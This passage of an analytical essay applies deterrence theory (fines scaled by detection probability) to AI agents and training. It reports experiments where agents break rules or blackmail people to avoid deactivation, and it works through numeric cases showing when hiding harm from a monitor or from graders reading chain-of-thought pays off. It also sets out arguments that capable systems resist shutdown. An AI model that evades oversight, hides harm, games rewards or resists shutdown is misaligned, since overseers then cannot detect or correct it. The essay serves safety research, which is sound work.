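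Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the rule when the instructions did not mention a fine, usually broke it when the fine was small and unlikely, and always obeyed again when the fine was large and likely. An agent that cared only about expected cost would not behave this way. Breaking the rule saves $2,400 without a fine and about $1,920 with the small one, so the small fine should, if anything, make the agent slightly more obedient. The daycare explanation fits this pattern, since a small fine may turn an obligation into a calculation that favours the cheaper supplier. But the words "unlikely but possible" may also have suggested that the state did not take the rule seriously.

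Other results are just as hard to explain by the expected fine. When the fine was large and likely, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time under the command but only 18% of the time when the instructions described certification as optional. With the smallest fine and the neutral wording, news that another company had paid a fine raised compliance from 8% to 92% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash. The news may well have made a fine seem more likely. But even if a $2,400 fine had been certain, it would only have cancelled the saving, so the expected fine alone gave the agents no reason to prefer a certified supplier.

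Orders from inside the company could also cancel the effect of a fine. When the instructions included a board policy of putting cost first, five models complied at most 4% of the time, whatever the fine. When an employee said the purchase was urgent, no model complied more than 9% of the time under the neutral wording with the small fine. Adding an instruction to obey the law regardless of what users asked restored 100% compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash.

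The experiment cannot test the multiplier, because the fine and its likelihood rose together. Gemini 3 Flash may have returned to 100% because the fine was larger, because it was more likely, or both. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to combine a large fine with an unlikely audit, as the multiplier prescribes for harms that are hard to detect.

Stating the likelihood in words adds uncertainty. If a model treated "unlikely but possible" as a 5% chance, the expected fine was $120 instead of $480. Each model had at most 25 trials per combination, and sometimes only 15 after the researchers excluded answers that named no supplier. With 25 trials, a compliance rate near 50% is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Gemini 3 Flash's fall from 100% to 34% is much too large to be chance, but Llama 4 Maverick's fall from 100% to 96% is a difference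 of one purchase.

The agents' messages also give some idea of how easily a supervisor could detect violations. Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 violations and found that in 4% of them the agent never mentioned the rule. In the other 96%, the message would have alerted an attentive reader. But most of these trials put the agent under extra pressure. In the basic trials, which varied only the wording and the fine, the agent never mentioned the rule in 7% to 27% of violations, depending on the model. The 27% figure is for Qwen 3.5 Flash, one of the most compliant models, and is uncertain because there were fewer violations to count. Still, a company that chooses a model because it rarely breaks rules may get one whose violations are harder to spot.

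### Audit probabilities stated as numbers

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, comes closer to isolating p because its instructions give the AI agent a numerical chance of an audit, set at 0%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 95%. In the scenario, taken from earlier research, the agent faces deactivation and can blackmail the people who make the decision. As the stated chance rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points across the three models tested, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1. All three date from 2025, so newer models may respond differently.

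The researchers also tried naming specific consequences of the harmful behaviour, such as layoffs in the engineering team or the deactivation of other copies of the agent. These had no consistent effect, but they fell on others and differed in kind rather than in size, so the result does not establish that certainty deters AI agents and severity does not. Raising the stated chance from 5% to 95% made the expected penalty 19 times as large, whatever the penalty was. The study does not show whether a 5% chance of a penalty 19 times as severe would have had the same effect.

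A stated audit probability may also make a model more likely to treat the scenario as a test. When the instructions called the scenario an evaluation, Sonnet 4's harmful behaviour fell to about the level seen with a high chance of an audit. R1's fell partway to that level, and Opus 4's hardly changed. For Sonnet 4 at least, some of the apparent deterrence may come from the model recognising a test.

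Some evidence suggests that models respond more to severity than to probability, at least where no penalty is involved. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) measured how often models inspected safety evidence before acting. When the severity described in the scenario rose from negligible to high, the inspection rate rose from 15% to 89% for OpenAI's o3 and from 51% to 98% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Changing the probability had much less effect. If models treated penalties the same way, a severe penalty that was rarely imposed would deter them more than a mild, certain one with the same expected value, and a penalty of h/p would be too high.

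Simulations that vary only the punishment give mixed results. In *Law in Silico* (2025), language models played the inhabitants of a country, and simulated crime fell as the stated punishment rose from minor penalties to years in prison. But a model that plays a shoplifter may be reproducing what its training data contain about shoplifters. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared models with people in a game where players contribute tokens and, in one version, can punish each other. Punishment raised people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens but lowered the models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

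### Whether agents work out the expected penalty

To respond to the expected penalty as the principle requires, an agent has to multiply the penalty by the chance of paying it. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models can do this. Models chose from a menu of reports, some truthful and some that left out or exaggerated factors. Leaving factors out had the highest expected payoff under one audit rule, and telling the truth did under another. When the menu showed each report's expected payoff, the models nearly always followed the incentive. When they had to work it out from a description of the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. A correctly calculated fine may therefore have little effect on an agent unless someone calculates the expected penalty for it.

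Repeated penalties might teach an agent to behave better even if it never calculates the expected penalty. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated an online marketplace in which language models wrote product listings and often invented features to attract buyers. The platform could not check these claims, but it lowered a seller's rating when buyers complained, and a lower rating meant fewer sales.

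Yang and colleagues applied the multiplier principle to their penalty. They assumed that buyers examine trusted sellers' claims less closely, so that a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the lowest rating as about one with a perfect rating. They therefore made the penalty for a given level of complaints 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect rating as for one with the lowest. If a misled buyer complained 46% of the time about the lowest-rated seller and 10% of the time about the highest-rated one, the expected penalty for a lie would be about the same for both sellers.

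A multiplier also enlarges penalties imposed by mistake. Satisfied buyers sometimes complain too, so the platform ignored complaints up to a level slightly above what an honest seller would attract. Honest sellers kept all of their sales with this allowance and 89% without it.

Yang and colleagues ran 30 sellers for six rounds and found that the penalty alone barely changed what they wrote. Sellers whose ratings fell when they lied made up about as much as sellers whose ratings stayed high. The sellers became more honest only when the software followed a fall in the rating with a short note reminding them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them. A neutral note at the same moments had almost no effect.

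When the note stayed in the seller's memory, the share of added features that were invented fell by 57 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B and 62 in Llama 3.3 70B, the two models that had invented the most. It fell by 17 points in GPT-4.1 mini and 34 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the seller in every round that invented features damage reputation and sales worked less well. The share stayed near 50%, compared with 6% to 31% with the triggered note.

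Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest, but they also report that when the note appeared in every round, it made sellers honest even if lying cost them nothing. The wording of the note can therefore change behaviour without a penalty, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the lost sales. They also did not compare sellers who faced the same expected penalty at different complaint rates, so they used the multiplier without testing it.

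### An experiment that would test the multiplier

Testing the principle requires varying the detection rate while holding the expected penalty fixed, and none of these experiments on agents did that. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did hold it fixed and found that frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. However, their fines were deducted from the reward during training, which changed the model itself. An agent that reads about a fine in its instructions could respond differently.

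Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing task would need only a few changes. Breaking the rule still saves $2,400, but the agent now sees the chance of a fine as a number, and the size of the fine makes up for it:

| Stated chance of the fine | Fine if the expected fine is $1,200 | Fine if the expected fine is $3,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,200 | $3,600 |
| 50% | $2,400 | $7,200 |
| 10% | $12,000 | $36,000 |
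| 1% | $120,000 | $360,000 |

If the principle holds, compliance should be the same within each column and higher in the right column, where the expected fine exceeds what the agent saves by breaking the rule. Both columns are necessary because equal compliance rates in a single column could mean either that the agent responds to the expected fine or that it ignores fines altogether. Additional trials with no fine would show whether mentioning one makes the agent less likely to comply.

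If compliance fell as the fine became less likely, the experiment could also measure how far a fine of h/p falls short. The researchers would keep the chance of a fine at 10% and raise the amount until the agent complied as often as it does when a $3,600 fine is certain. If that took a fine of $54,000 instead of $36,000, the right multiplier for this agent would be 15 instead of 10.

The test would need many more trials. With 25 trials per cell, the difference between two compliance rates near 50% is uncertain by about plus or minus 28 percentage points. About 200 per cell would reduce that to 10 points. The trials should also cover different purchases and rules, because 200 answers to the same prompt could all reflect a quirk in its wording. The wording of the rule should stay the same when the fine changes, because wording had large effects in the original experiment. Half the trials could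 state the expected fine, to test whether agents that don't respond to it don't care about it or just don't calculate it.

A fine of $360,000 for buying the wrong toner may look to the agent like a mistake or a test. The researchers could check for this suspicion by reading the agent's reasoning, where it is available, and by adding trials that openly describe the task as an evaluation. They should also tell the agent that the company can afford the fine. Otherwise the agent might reasonably treat the largest fines as uncollectable, and the experiment would measure the effect of a penalty ceiling instead of the response to p.

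Agents may respond differently to a chance they are told than to one they learn by experience. In a version of the test with repeated purchases, the software would impose fines at random at the chosen rate, and the agent would see only its own record. An agent that broke the rule 50 times, with a 1% chance of a fine each time, would have a 61% chance of never being fined. Rare, large fines could therefore fail to deter most agents, even if agents respond correctly when they know the odds.

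The test should also include the managers who write an agent's instructions, because the fine had almost no effect on five of the models Okamoto and colleagues tested when board policy put cost first. The researchers could show managers the same fines and let them decide what to tell the agent, or whether to block uncertified suppliers in the purchasing software. If managers respond to the expected fine, the multiplier can deter the company even when the agent ignores the fine.

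## Scaling penalties when an AI system is trained

A penalty during training changes the agent itself, whereas an agent may ignore a fine described in its instructions. After each attempt at a task, called an episode, reinforcement learning makes similar episodes more likely if the reward was above average and less likely if it was below. A penalty is a negative reward. If an agent gets 3 points for finishing a task and loses 20 for harm it did along the way, the episode scores −17, and training makes similar episodes less likely.

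The agent doesn't need to know that the penalty exists, because training averages over episodes. If harmful episodes score 3 when nobody notices the harm and −17 when somebody does, and each happens half the time, the adjustments to the agent add up to roughly what they would if every harmful episode scored −7.

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose that human supervisors train an AI system by giving it negative rewards when it violates someone's rights, for example by injuring people or damaging property. Graver violations would bring larger penalties. Only the size of a penalty relative to the other rewards matters, since doubling all rewards and penalties leaves the best behaviour unchanged. They therefore start from R, the most the system can earn from its task, and set the penalty at R/v, where v is a probability.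 They describe v as the probability with which the system should respect the right, but the formula works only if v is the smallest chance of a violation that should stop the system. If R is 3 points and v is 1%, the penalty is 300 points, because a 1% chance of losing 300 points cancels a gain of 3.

R/v resembles h/p, but it is based on the offender's gain, as Bentham's rule was, and v is the chance that the harm happens, not the chance that anyone catches it. If supervisors caught half of all violations, the penalty would have to be 600. The formula also requires an upper limit on the gain, and Bajgar and Horenovsky warn that an unlimited task reward could outweigh the penalty.

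### Random audits during training

Suppose a developer cannot afford to inspect every episode, so it inspects a share p of them at random. Whenever an inspection finds a harm h, the developer deducts h/p. It deducts nothing from the episodes it does not inspect. The average penalty for a harmful episode is

p × (h/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = h

which is what it would be if the developer inspected everything and deducted h each time. In the simplest training methods, each adjustment is proportional to the reward, so the average adjustment is also the same. With a harm of 1 point and an audit rate of 1%, a thousand harmful episodes lead to about ten penalties of 100 instead of a thousand penalties of 1.

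Statisticians use the same method, which they call inverse-probability weighting. If surveyors interview one household in 100 in the cities and one in 20 in the villages, they count each city answer 100 times and each village answer 20 times. Likewise, a developer can inspect 10% of coding episodes and 1% of conversations, then multiply penalties by 10 for the coding episodes and by 100 for the conversations.

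The developer has a large advantage over a court or regulator because it chose the audit rate and doesn't have to estimate it. However, no multiplier can make up for episodes that have no chance of being audited. For example, if the developer keeps no record of what an agent does in some outside program, it will never penalise harm done there.

With random audits, scaling the penalties also doesn't increase the average penalty caused by an inspector's mistakes. Suppose the inspector wrongly finds harm of size 1 in 2% of the harmless episodes it audits. At an audit rate of 1%, penalties are multiplied by 100, so the average harmless episode loses 0.01 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.02 points, the same as if the inspector audited every episode.

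### The noise in rare penalties

The average is right, but individual penalties are far from it. A harmful episode costs h/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the average of the squared penalty is p × (h/p)² = h²/p. Subtracting the square of the average gives the variance, the usual measure of how widely results scatter:

variance = h²/p − h² = h²(1 − p)/p

For a harm of 1 and an audit rate of 1%, the variance of the penalty for one episode is 99, so the standard deviation is about 10, or ten times the harm. Yun calls the factor (1 − p)/p the punitive multiplier. For a given harm, the variance therefore grows in proportion to the amount a court would add to compensatory damages.

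Averaging over more episodes reduces the noise. The last column of the table gives how many harmful episodes are needed to reduce the standard deviation of the average penalty to a tenth of the harm.

| Audit rate | Penalty for a harm of 1 | Variance | Chance that ten harmful episodes bring no penalty | Harmful episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 35% | 900 |
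| 1% | 100 | 99 | 90% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 | 99% | 99,900 |

The fourth column matters because the training process usually adjusts the system after each batch of episodes. Suppose a batch contains ten harmful episodes, each of which earns the agent 0.3 points more than honest work would. At an audit rate of 1%, over 90% of such batches contain no penalty. The harmful episodes in them earn 3 extra points in total, so the adjustment makes the harm more frequent. Nearly all the other batches contain a single penalty of 100, which brings the total to −97. The long-run average of −7 per batch is correct, but it comes from a few large adjustments against harm that outweigh many small ones in its favor.

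A very large training update can do damage of its own. If the penalty applies to the whole episode, the update discourages everything the agent did, including the useful parts. Training may also end before the penalties average out. If each harmful act has a 1% chance of being detected and the agent commits only 100 of them during training, there is a 37% chance that it never receives a penalty.

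A developer can limit the size of any reward or penalty, which is known as clipping, to keep one batch from changing the system too much. The limit acts as a penalty ceiling, so the test from the legal cases, p ≥ h/F, still applies. With a limit of 10 points and a harm of 1, the audit rate has to be at least 10%. At 1%, clipping reduces the variance from 99 to 0.99, but it also reduces the average penalty from 1 to 0.1. That is less than the 0.3 the agent earns from the harm, so training now makes the harm more frequent in the long run as well.

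Some training methods undo the multiplier less visibly, by dividing the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. Suppose ten episodes would all have earned the same reward, but one of them receives a penalty. After the division, that episode's reward is three below the average whether the penalty was 10 or 1,000. A developer using such a method would have to apply the multiplier after the division for it to have any effect.

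Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest training a model to estimate the penalty that a planned action deserves. A developer can use such a model to reduce the noise without changing the average penalty, by deducting the model's estimate, g, from every episode and a further (h − g)/p from the episodes it audits at random. The average is still h, but the variance falls to (h − g)²(1 − p)/p. If the model estimates 0.9 for a harm of 1, the variance at an audit rate of 1% is 0.99 instead of 99. If the agent finds a kind of harm that the model scores at zero, the variance returns to 99, so the method helps least with harms the model fails to recognise.

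### When the agent's behaviour changes the detection rate

Now suppose that an automatic monitor replaces the random audits. An agent can gain 3 points by doing 10 points of harm. The monitor notices the harm half the time, so the developer follows the multiplier principle and sets the penalty at 20. But the agent can also do the same harm in a way that the monitor notices only 1% of the time. The average scores are

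- visible harm: 3 − 0.5 × 20 = −7
- hidden harm: 3 − 0.01 × 20 = 2.8
- honest work: 0

Training moves the agent away from visible harm, as the developer intended. But hidden harm scores better than honest work, so if the agent ever tries it, training makes it more frequent. A larger penalty changes the scores as follows:

| Penalty | Visible harm | Hidden harm | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 | 2.9 | 0 |
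| 20 | −7 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 200 | −97 | 1 | 0 |
| 300 | −147 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | −197 | −1 | 0 |

Only a penalty above 300 makes honest work the best choice. Below that, raising the penalty widens the gap between visible and hidden harm but doesn't change which behaviour is the best choice.

An agent in training can come to hide its harms without intending to, whereas a company has to decide to hide them and usually has to pay to do so. The agent's behaviour varies from one episode to the next, and any harmful variation that the monitor misses keeps its 3 points. The outcome therefore depends on whether the agent finds such a variation before the penalties have made every kind of harmful behaviour rare, so a heavy penalty early in training could help, although it would not remove a hidden variation that the agent had already found.

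The developer may mistake a drop in caught episodes for a drop in harm. If the agent does visible harm in 100 episodes, the monitor catches about 50. If training then leads the agent to do hidden harm in 500 episodes, the monitor catches about 5. The number of caught episodes has fallen by 90%, while the number of harmful episodes has risen fivefold.

In principle, the developer could recalculate the penalty for each behaviour, as Craswell proposed for firms. It would deduct 20 points when it caught visible harm and 1,000 when it caught hidden harm, so both behaviours would average −7. But the developer would have to know that the monitor catches this kind of hiding 1% of the time, even though it learns of only one case in 100. It would also have to deduct the 1,000 points without clipping.

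False alarms make large penalties even harder to use. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags honest work 0.5% of the time. At a penalty of 300, honest work loses 1.5 points on average and hidden harm breaks even, so hidden harm is again the better choice. Honest work comes out ahead only if the penalty exceeds 600, and it then loses more than 3 points on average. If the monitor flags honest work as often as it catches hidden harm, no penalty works, because hidden harm stays 3 points ahead.

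Random audits solve only part of this problem, because they fix the chance that an episode is inspected but not the chance that the inspector recognises what happened in it. Suppose the developer inspects 10% of episodes and deducts 100 points for each harm of 10 that inspectors recognise. If they recognise 90% of visible harms and 5% of hidden ones, visible harm scores 3 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = −6 on average and hidden harm scores 3 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 2.5. The tenfold scaling corrects for the episodes nobody inspected, but not for the harms that inspectors miss.

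Published studies have found that penalizing the misconduct a monitor detects can reduce that misconduct, but can also teach systems to continue it in forms the monitor misses. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, predicts that training against a detector that reads a system's thoughts will select partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In the example, training selects for honesty if the penalty is above 300 points and for hiding if it is below.

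### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they act, which developers call a chain of thought. This helps a monitor because a model that plans to cheat may write the plan down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and says the company measures it during training and before release. Monitorability is closely related to the first link in the detection rate, the chance that somebody notices.

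On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning under which automated graders, the programs that score a model's work, should not see its chain of thought. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, this is meant to keep models from learning to evade monitors that read the reasoning. If the reward doesn't depend on the chain of thought, a model gains no reward directly by leaving its plans out of it.

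This practice lets some harm go unpenalised. Suppose the only sign that an agent did harm is a sentence in its reasoning, which the grader cannot read. The grader deducts nothing, so the agent keeps its 3 points whether or not it wrote the sentence. The reward therefore still encourages the harm, although it no longer encourages the agent to conceal it. For this reason, OpenAI's guidelines rely on penalties for what graders can see in a model's actions. They recommend that graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and that staff and AI agents check the training data so that such exploits do not earn rewards.

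The guidelines also call for live monitoring that can alert staff and pause a training run. A pause uses what the monitor found without turning it into a negative reward. Some pressure to hide remains, because if engineers kept changing the training until the alarms stopped, they would also be selecting for systems that don't set them off, though far more slowly than a penalty in every batch would.

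*A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that graders accidentally had access to the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI argued that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. This is somewhat reassuring about accidental access, but it provides little evidence about deliberate penalties. A grader that can read the reasoning gives the model a strong incentive to hide things only if the grader's scores depend on what the model admits there.

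### Physical feedback and human sanctions

The penalties discussed so far can only follow if somebody notices the harm. An AI system learns many other things without anyone noticing its mistakes. If a coding agent wrongly believes that a function returns a number, its program crashes whether or not anyone is watching. Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is associated with an argument in which this difference is a central reason to expect advanced AI systems to become capable without becoming safe.

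Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that training pushes AI systems towards accurate and useful thinking, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about it. A system's goals can vary independently of this, he argues, and nothing similar pushes them towards what its developers want. In Yudkowsky's terms, reality "hits back" at wrong predictions, but there is no such feedback on goals that fit the training cases and go wrong on a wider range of cases.

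Soares illustrates this with an imaginary developer, OpenMind, that trains a system in simulated worlds. OpenMind trains the system to stop convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely and to let operators shut it down. Both lessons seem to work. When the system later becomes far more capable, it still avoids wishful thinking, because wishful thinking leads to failure everywhere, but it no longer lets operators shut it down, because being shut down gets in the way of almost any goal it might have.

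Neither author writes about detection rates, but the argument bears directly on p, the probability of detection. When a false belief causes a failure, the failure itself provides the correction without anyone having to attribute, pursue or prove it, so p is effectively one. When an agent deceives a customer and finishes its task, its reward falls only if somebody finds out, so p may be close to zero.

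The multiplier closes the part of this gap that comes only from how rarely harms are detected. Under random audits with a detection rate of 1%, correctly judged harms produce the same average signal as they would if every one were penalized, though with the extra noise described above. The multiplier can't close the gap when the agent can influence p, because an agent that conceals a deception from an inspector avoids the penalty, whereas a faulty bridge is just as weak if its designer conceals the fault.

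The multiplier also does not correct an observer's errors. Yudkowsky points out that human raters make regular and predictable mistakes, so a system that learns perfectly from their ratings learns the mistakes too. If raters consistently record a harm of 10 as a harm of 2, dividing by the audit rate makes up for the episodes they did not see, but the average penalty is still 2 instead of 10.

The hardest case for the multiplier is when two systems avoid harm during training for different reasons. One gives weight to the people affected, while the other pursues an unrelated goal and avoids harm only because harm would draw a penalty. If both behave well throughout training, neither is penalized, and the multiplier cannot separate them because any number times zero is zero. They may behave differently after training, when nobody is checking and penalties no longer apply.

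One reply is that developers choose what a system is penalised for. If they test its conduct as often and as carefully as its knowledge, bad conduct will be penalised as much as a false belief. Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* makes a related point against the comparison with evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but produced humans who use contraception. It argues that researchers, unlike evolution, can punish a system for specific things it should not do and train the whole system directly. Soares accepts that people who can foresee the difficulties have a better chance than natural selection had. The reply is strong for conduct that developers can recognise, but it assumes that they can detect hidden conduct, which is the point in question.

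Feedback can also become more precise as training goes on. A system that has learned a crude rule against lying will lose points when that rule gives the wrong answer, which pushes it towards a better rule. This weakens the claim that nothing pulls a partly learned value towards the intended one. But this correction happens only in cases that somebody grades correctly.

The contrast between beliefs and conduct is also not sharp, because the feedback that trains skills often depends on an observer too. A coding agent learns from a crash only if a test records it, and the agent can learn to pass the test without fixing the program. When people rate essays or advice, a false statement that pleases them earns a reward. It may be more useful to distinguish errors by whether a reliable measurement exposes them. Many false beliefs are not exposed this way, but some harms, such as deleted files,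 are.

Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal suggests another way to narrow the gap, which is to train the system to predict harm. The system would learn to estimate whether a court or similar body would find that a planned action violated someone's rights, and where there was a ruling, a wrong estimate could be corrected like any other false belief. They hope that a system's ability to foresee violations will grow along with its ability to foresee the other consequences of its actions. Soares would presumably accept that it might, since he already expected models to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. He did not find this reassuring, because a system can know the right answer without acting on it. Bajgar and Horenovsky treat that as a separate problem, and would block any action whose estimated risk exceeded a threshold instead of relying on the penalty alone.

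Much of the remaining disagreement is about how closely people will supervise these systems. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, sets out the opposite case, that good values generalise further than capabilities do, and traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about autonomy and supervision. Its own conclusion is mostly pessimistic, though it suggests some approaches that might work. If people can check most of what a system does, p is high and a modest multiplier is enough. Yudkowsky expects that they won't be able to, because people cannot foresee all the consequences of a plan made by something cleverer than they are. In the example with the monitor, a more capable agent might cut the detection rate for hidden harm from 1% to 0.1%. The penalty needed to make honesty the better choice would then rise from 300 to 3,000, and the developer would have to know that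 the detection rate had fallen to make the correction.

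## Raising the detection rate instead of the penalty

When a detection rate falls to a tenth of its former level, an authority can make the penalty ten times larger or spend money to raise the rate again. Becker's argument favours the larger penalty because a fine only moves money from the offender to the state, whereas inspections use up labour and equipment.

In their 1998 survey, Polinsky and Shavell consider a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection. Raising the fine to $10,000 and cutting the chance to 10% keeps the expected fine at $1,000, so it deters people as much as before and requires fewer inspectors. The authority can keep raising the fine and cutting detection until the fine reaches the most that offenders can pay. In the running example, a fine of 20 million euros at a detection rate of 50% becomes 100 million at 10%. If the authority supervises 1,000 companies and finds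 harms only through inspections, which cost 100,000 euros each, the change saves 40 million a year.

Once the fine is at its maximum, Polinsky and Shavell would cut detection a little further. If the maximum is 20 million euros and the authority lowers p from 50% to 49%, the expected fine falls from 10 million to 9.8 million. The only additional companies that go ahead are those that gain between 9.8 and 10 million from causing a harm of 10 million. Each of them costs society at most 200,000 euros, so the first small cuts in inspection save more than society loses from the additional violations.

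Detection also has costs beyond the inspectors. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, separate fixed costs, such as testing the water in a lake, from costs that arise with each offender, such as prosecution. Only the second sort belongs in the fine, because one more polluter doesn't make the water tests more expensive. If the authority opens an investigation after a share p of harms, a share q of investigations ends in a fine, each investigation costs s and collecting each fine costs k, the fine should be

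h/(p × q) + s/q + k

Each cost is divided by the probability, when it arises, that the offender will eventually pay the fine. With a harm of 10 million, p = 0.5, q = 0.8, s = 1 million and k = 200,000, the fine is 26.45 million. These costs limit how far an authority should raise the detection rate. Even if it could find every offender at no cost, it would still have to pay to prosecute them all, so the best detection rate might be below 100%.

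### Risk, ceilings and mistakes

Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, were the first to show that the highest fine is generally not the best one when offenders dislike risk. Imagine a business owner with 1 million euros whose wellbeing depends on the square root of what he has left. Leaving aside any money he makes from the offence, the three penalties in this table are equally bad for him:

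| Chance of the fine | Fine | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €190,000 | €190,000 |
| 20% | €750,000 | €150,000 |
| 10% | €1,000,000 | €100,000 |

In the last row, the owner is as badly off as if he had paid 190,000 euros, but the state receives only 100,000 on average. The 90,000 difference is the cost of the risk, and nobody gains from it. Suppose there are 1,000 such owners and an inspection costs 10,000 euros. Moving from the first row to the last saves 9 million in inspections. Becker's trade is worth making if 50 owners offend, because the cost of risk is then 4.5 million, but not if 200 offend, because that cost rises to 18 million and exceeds the savings.

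The objection matters less for a large company whose shareholders have also invested in many others, and less under fault-based liability. If courts judge fault correctly, everyone takes the required care and nobody is fined, so Polinsky and Shavell find that the highest fine is again the cheapest policy.

Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, considers acts that society would like to stop altogether, such as tax evasion. Deterring everybody usually costs too much, and the people who still commit these acts bear the risk of a fine. Kaplow argues that it may be worth enforcing the law more than deterrence alone would justify, because fewer people then bear that risk.

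The penalty ceiling provides another reason to inspect more. A single inspection often reveals both small and large violations, so the authority cannot choose a separate detection rate for each. Suppose offenders can pay at most 50 million euros. At a detection rate of 10%, the authority can charge the full penalty only for harms of up to 5 million. At 40%, it can do so for harms of up to 20 million, and the fine for a harm of 1 million falls from 10 million to 2.5 million. If the authority cut inspections and raised fines to compensate, it would weaken deterrence for large harms, whose fines cannot rise above the ceiling.

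Polinsky and Shavell show that fining innocent companies weakens deterrence, just as clearing guilty ones does, because a company that may be fined anyway gains less by obeying the law. Suppose the authority investigates half of all companies, and of those it investigates, it clears 20% of the guilty ones and fines 10% of the innocent ones. With a fine of 20 million, breaking the law raises a company's expected fine by 7 million, compared with 10 million if the authority made no mistakes. Restoring the difference to 10 million takes a fine of 28.6 million, which gives an innocent company an expected fine of 1.4 million.

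This alone doesn't favour more detection over larger fines. If the authority investigates 10% of companies and sets the fine at 143 million, an innocent company still expects to pay 1.4 million. Inspecting more helps the innocent only if one wrongful fine of 143 million does more damage than five of 28.6 million. It may well, since the larger fine could bankrupt a company that would survive the smaller one, and people who dislike risk would also prefer a higher chance of a smaller fine. Polinsky and Shavell add that law-abiding people often far outnumber offenders, so accounting for the risk they bear can lower the best fine considerably.

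### Who bears the cost of false accusations

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, September 2026) analyses raising the detection rate with a model of a lender that scores loan applicants, some of whom can fake what they report. In one example, an applicant can reach the required score honestly by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or by inflating a report of assets, which costs 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant, rejection 0, and getting caught −1, so getting caught is 2 worse than being accepted. If the lender checks 5% of asset reports, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, and the applicant fakes. If it checks 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential.

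Write D for the advantage of faking before any checks, here 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and Δ for severity, the whole gap between being accepted and being caught. Severity includes the lost loan as well as any fine. An applicant is deterred when

p × Δ ≥ D

so a detection rate of 20% with a severity of 2 works as well as 10% with 4. As in Becker's argument, applicants respond only to the product.

The checks also flag honest applicants by mistake. Let q be the share of applicants who are qualified and honest, αp the chance that one of them is wrongly flagged, and cp the cost of the checks. Both the checks and the mistakes cost the lender money, and both become rarer as p falls. The lender therefore chooses the highest severity the law allows and as few checks as possible. A planner who cares about everyone also counts the harm to each wrongly accused applicant. If that harm is κΔ²/2, where κ is the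 weight the planner gives it, the best severity is

Δ* = √(2(qα + c) / (κqα))

and the best detection rate is D/Δ*. Take the parameter values from one of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's illustrations: q = 0.5, α = 0.16, c = 0.12, κ = 0.22, D = 0.85 and a legal limit of 8 on severity. The formula then gives

| | Severity | Detection rate | Honest applicants wrongly flagged | Harm to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
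| Planner | 4.8 | 18% | 2.9% | 2.5 |
| Lender | 8 | 11% | 1.7% | 7.0 |

The planner accuses more innocent people than the lender but hurts each of them much less. The total harm per 1,000 honest applicants is about 71 under the planner's policy and 120 under the lender's. Extra checks and rejections of good applicants offset most of this advantage. Overall, the planner's policy is better by the equivalent of about one more correct decision per 100 applicants.

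D does not appear in the formula for severity, so if faking becomes more tempting, the planner should check more often and leave the penalty alone, the opposite of Becker's advice. This result assumes that harm grows with the square of severity. If harm grew only in proportion to severity, halving the number of false accusations and doubling the penalty would leave total harm unchanged, and the planner would set the maximum legal penalty, as the lender does. Even with squared harm, the planner sets the maximum if κ is below about 0.08.

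More checks also stop helping once p × Δ reaches D, because nobody is left to deter and further checks only catch honest people. In one of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's simulations, where the penalty is fixed, the lender prefers a rate of about 80%, while the best rate for society is about 75%. A lender that ignores the wrongly accused therefore checks slightly too much when the penalty is fixed, but too little when it can raise the penalty instead.

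These results are theoretical and apply to applicants who know the detection rate and have no right of appeal. They are relevant to public enforcement because a regulator can be in the lender's position. If it pays for inspections while others pay the wrongful fines, it has a reason to inspect rarely and punish severely.

### Letting offenders report themselves

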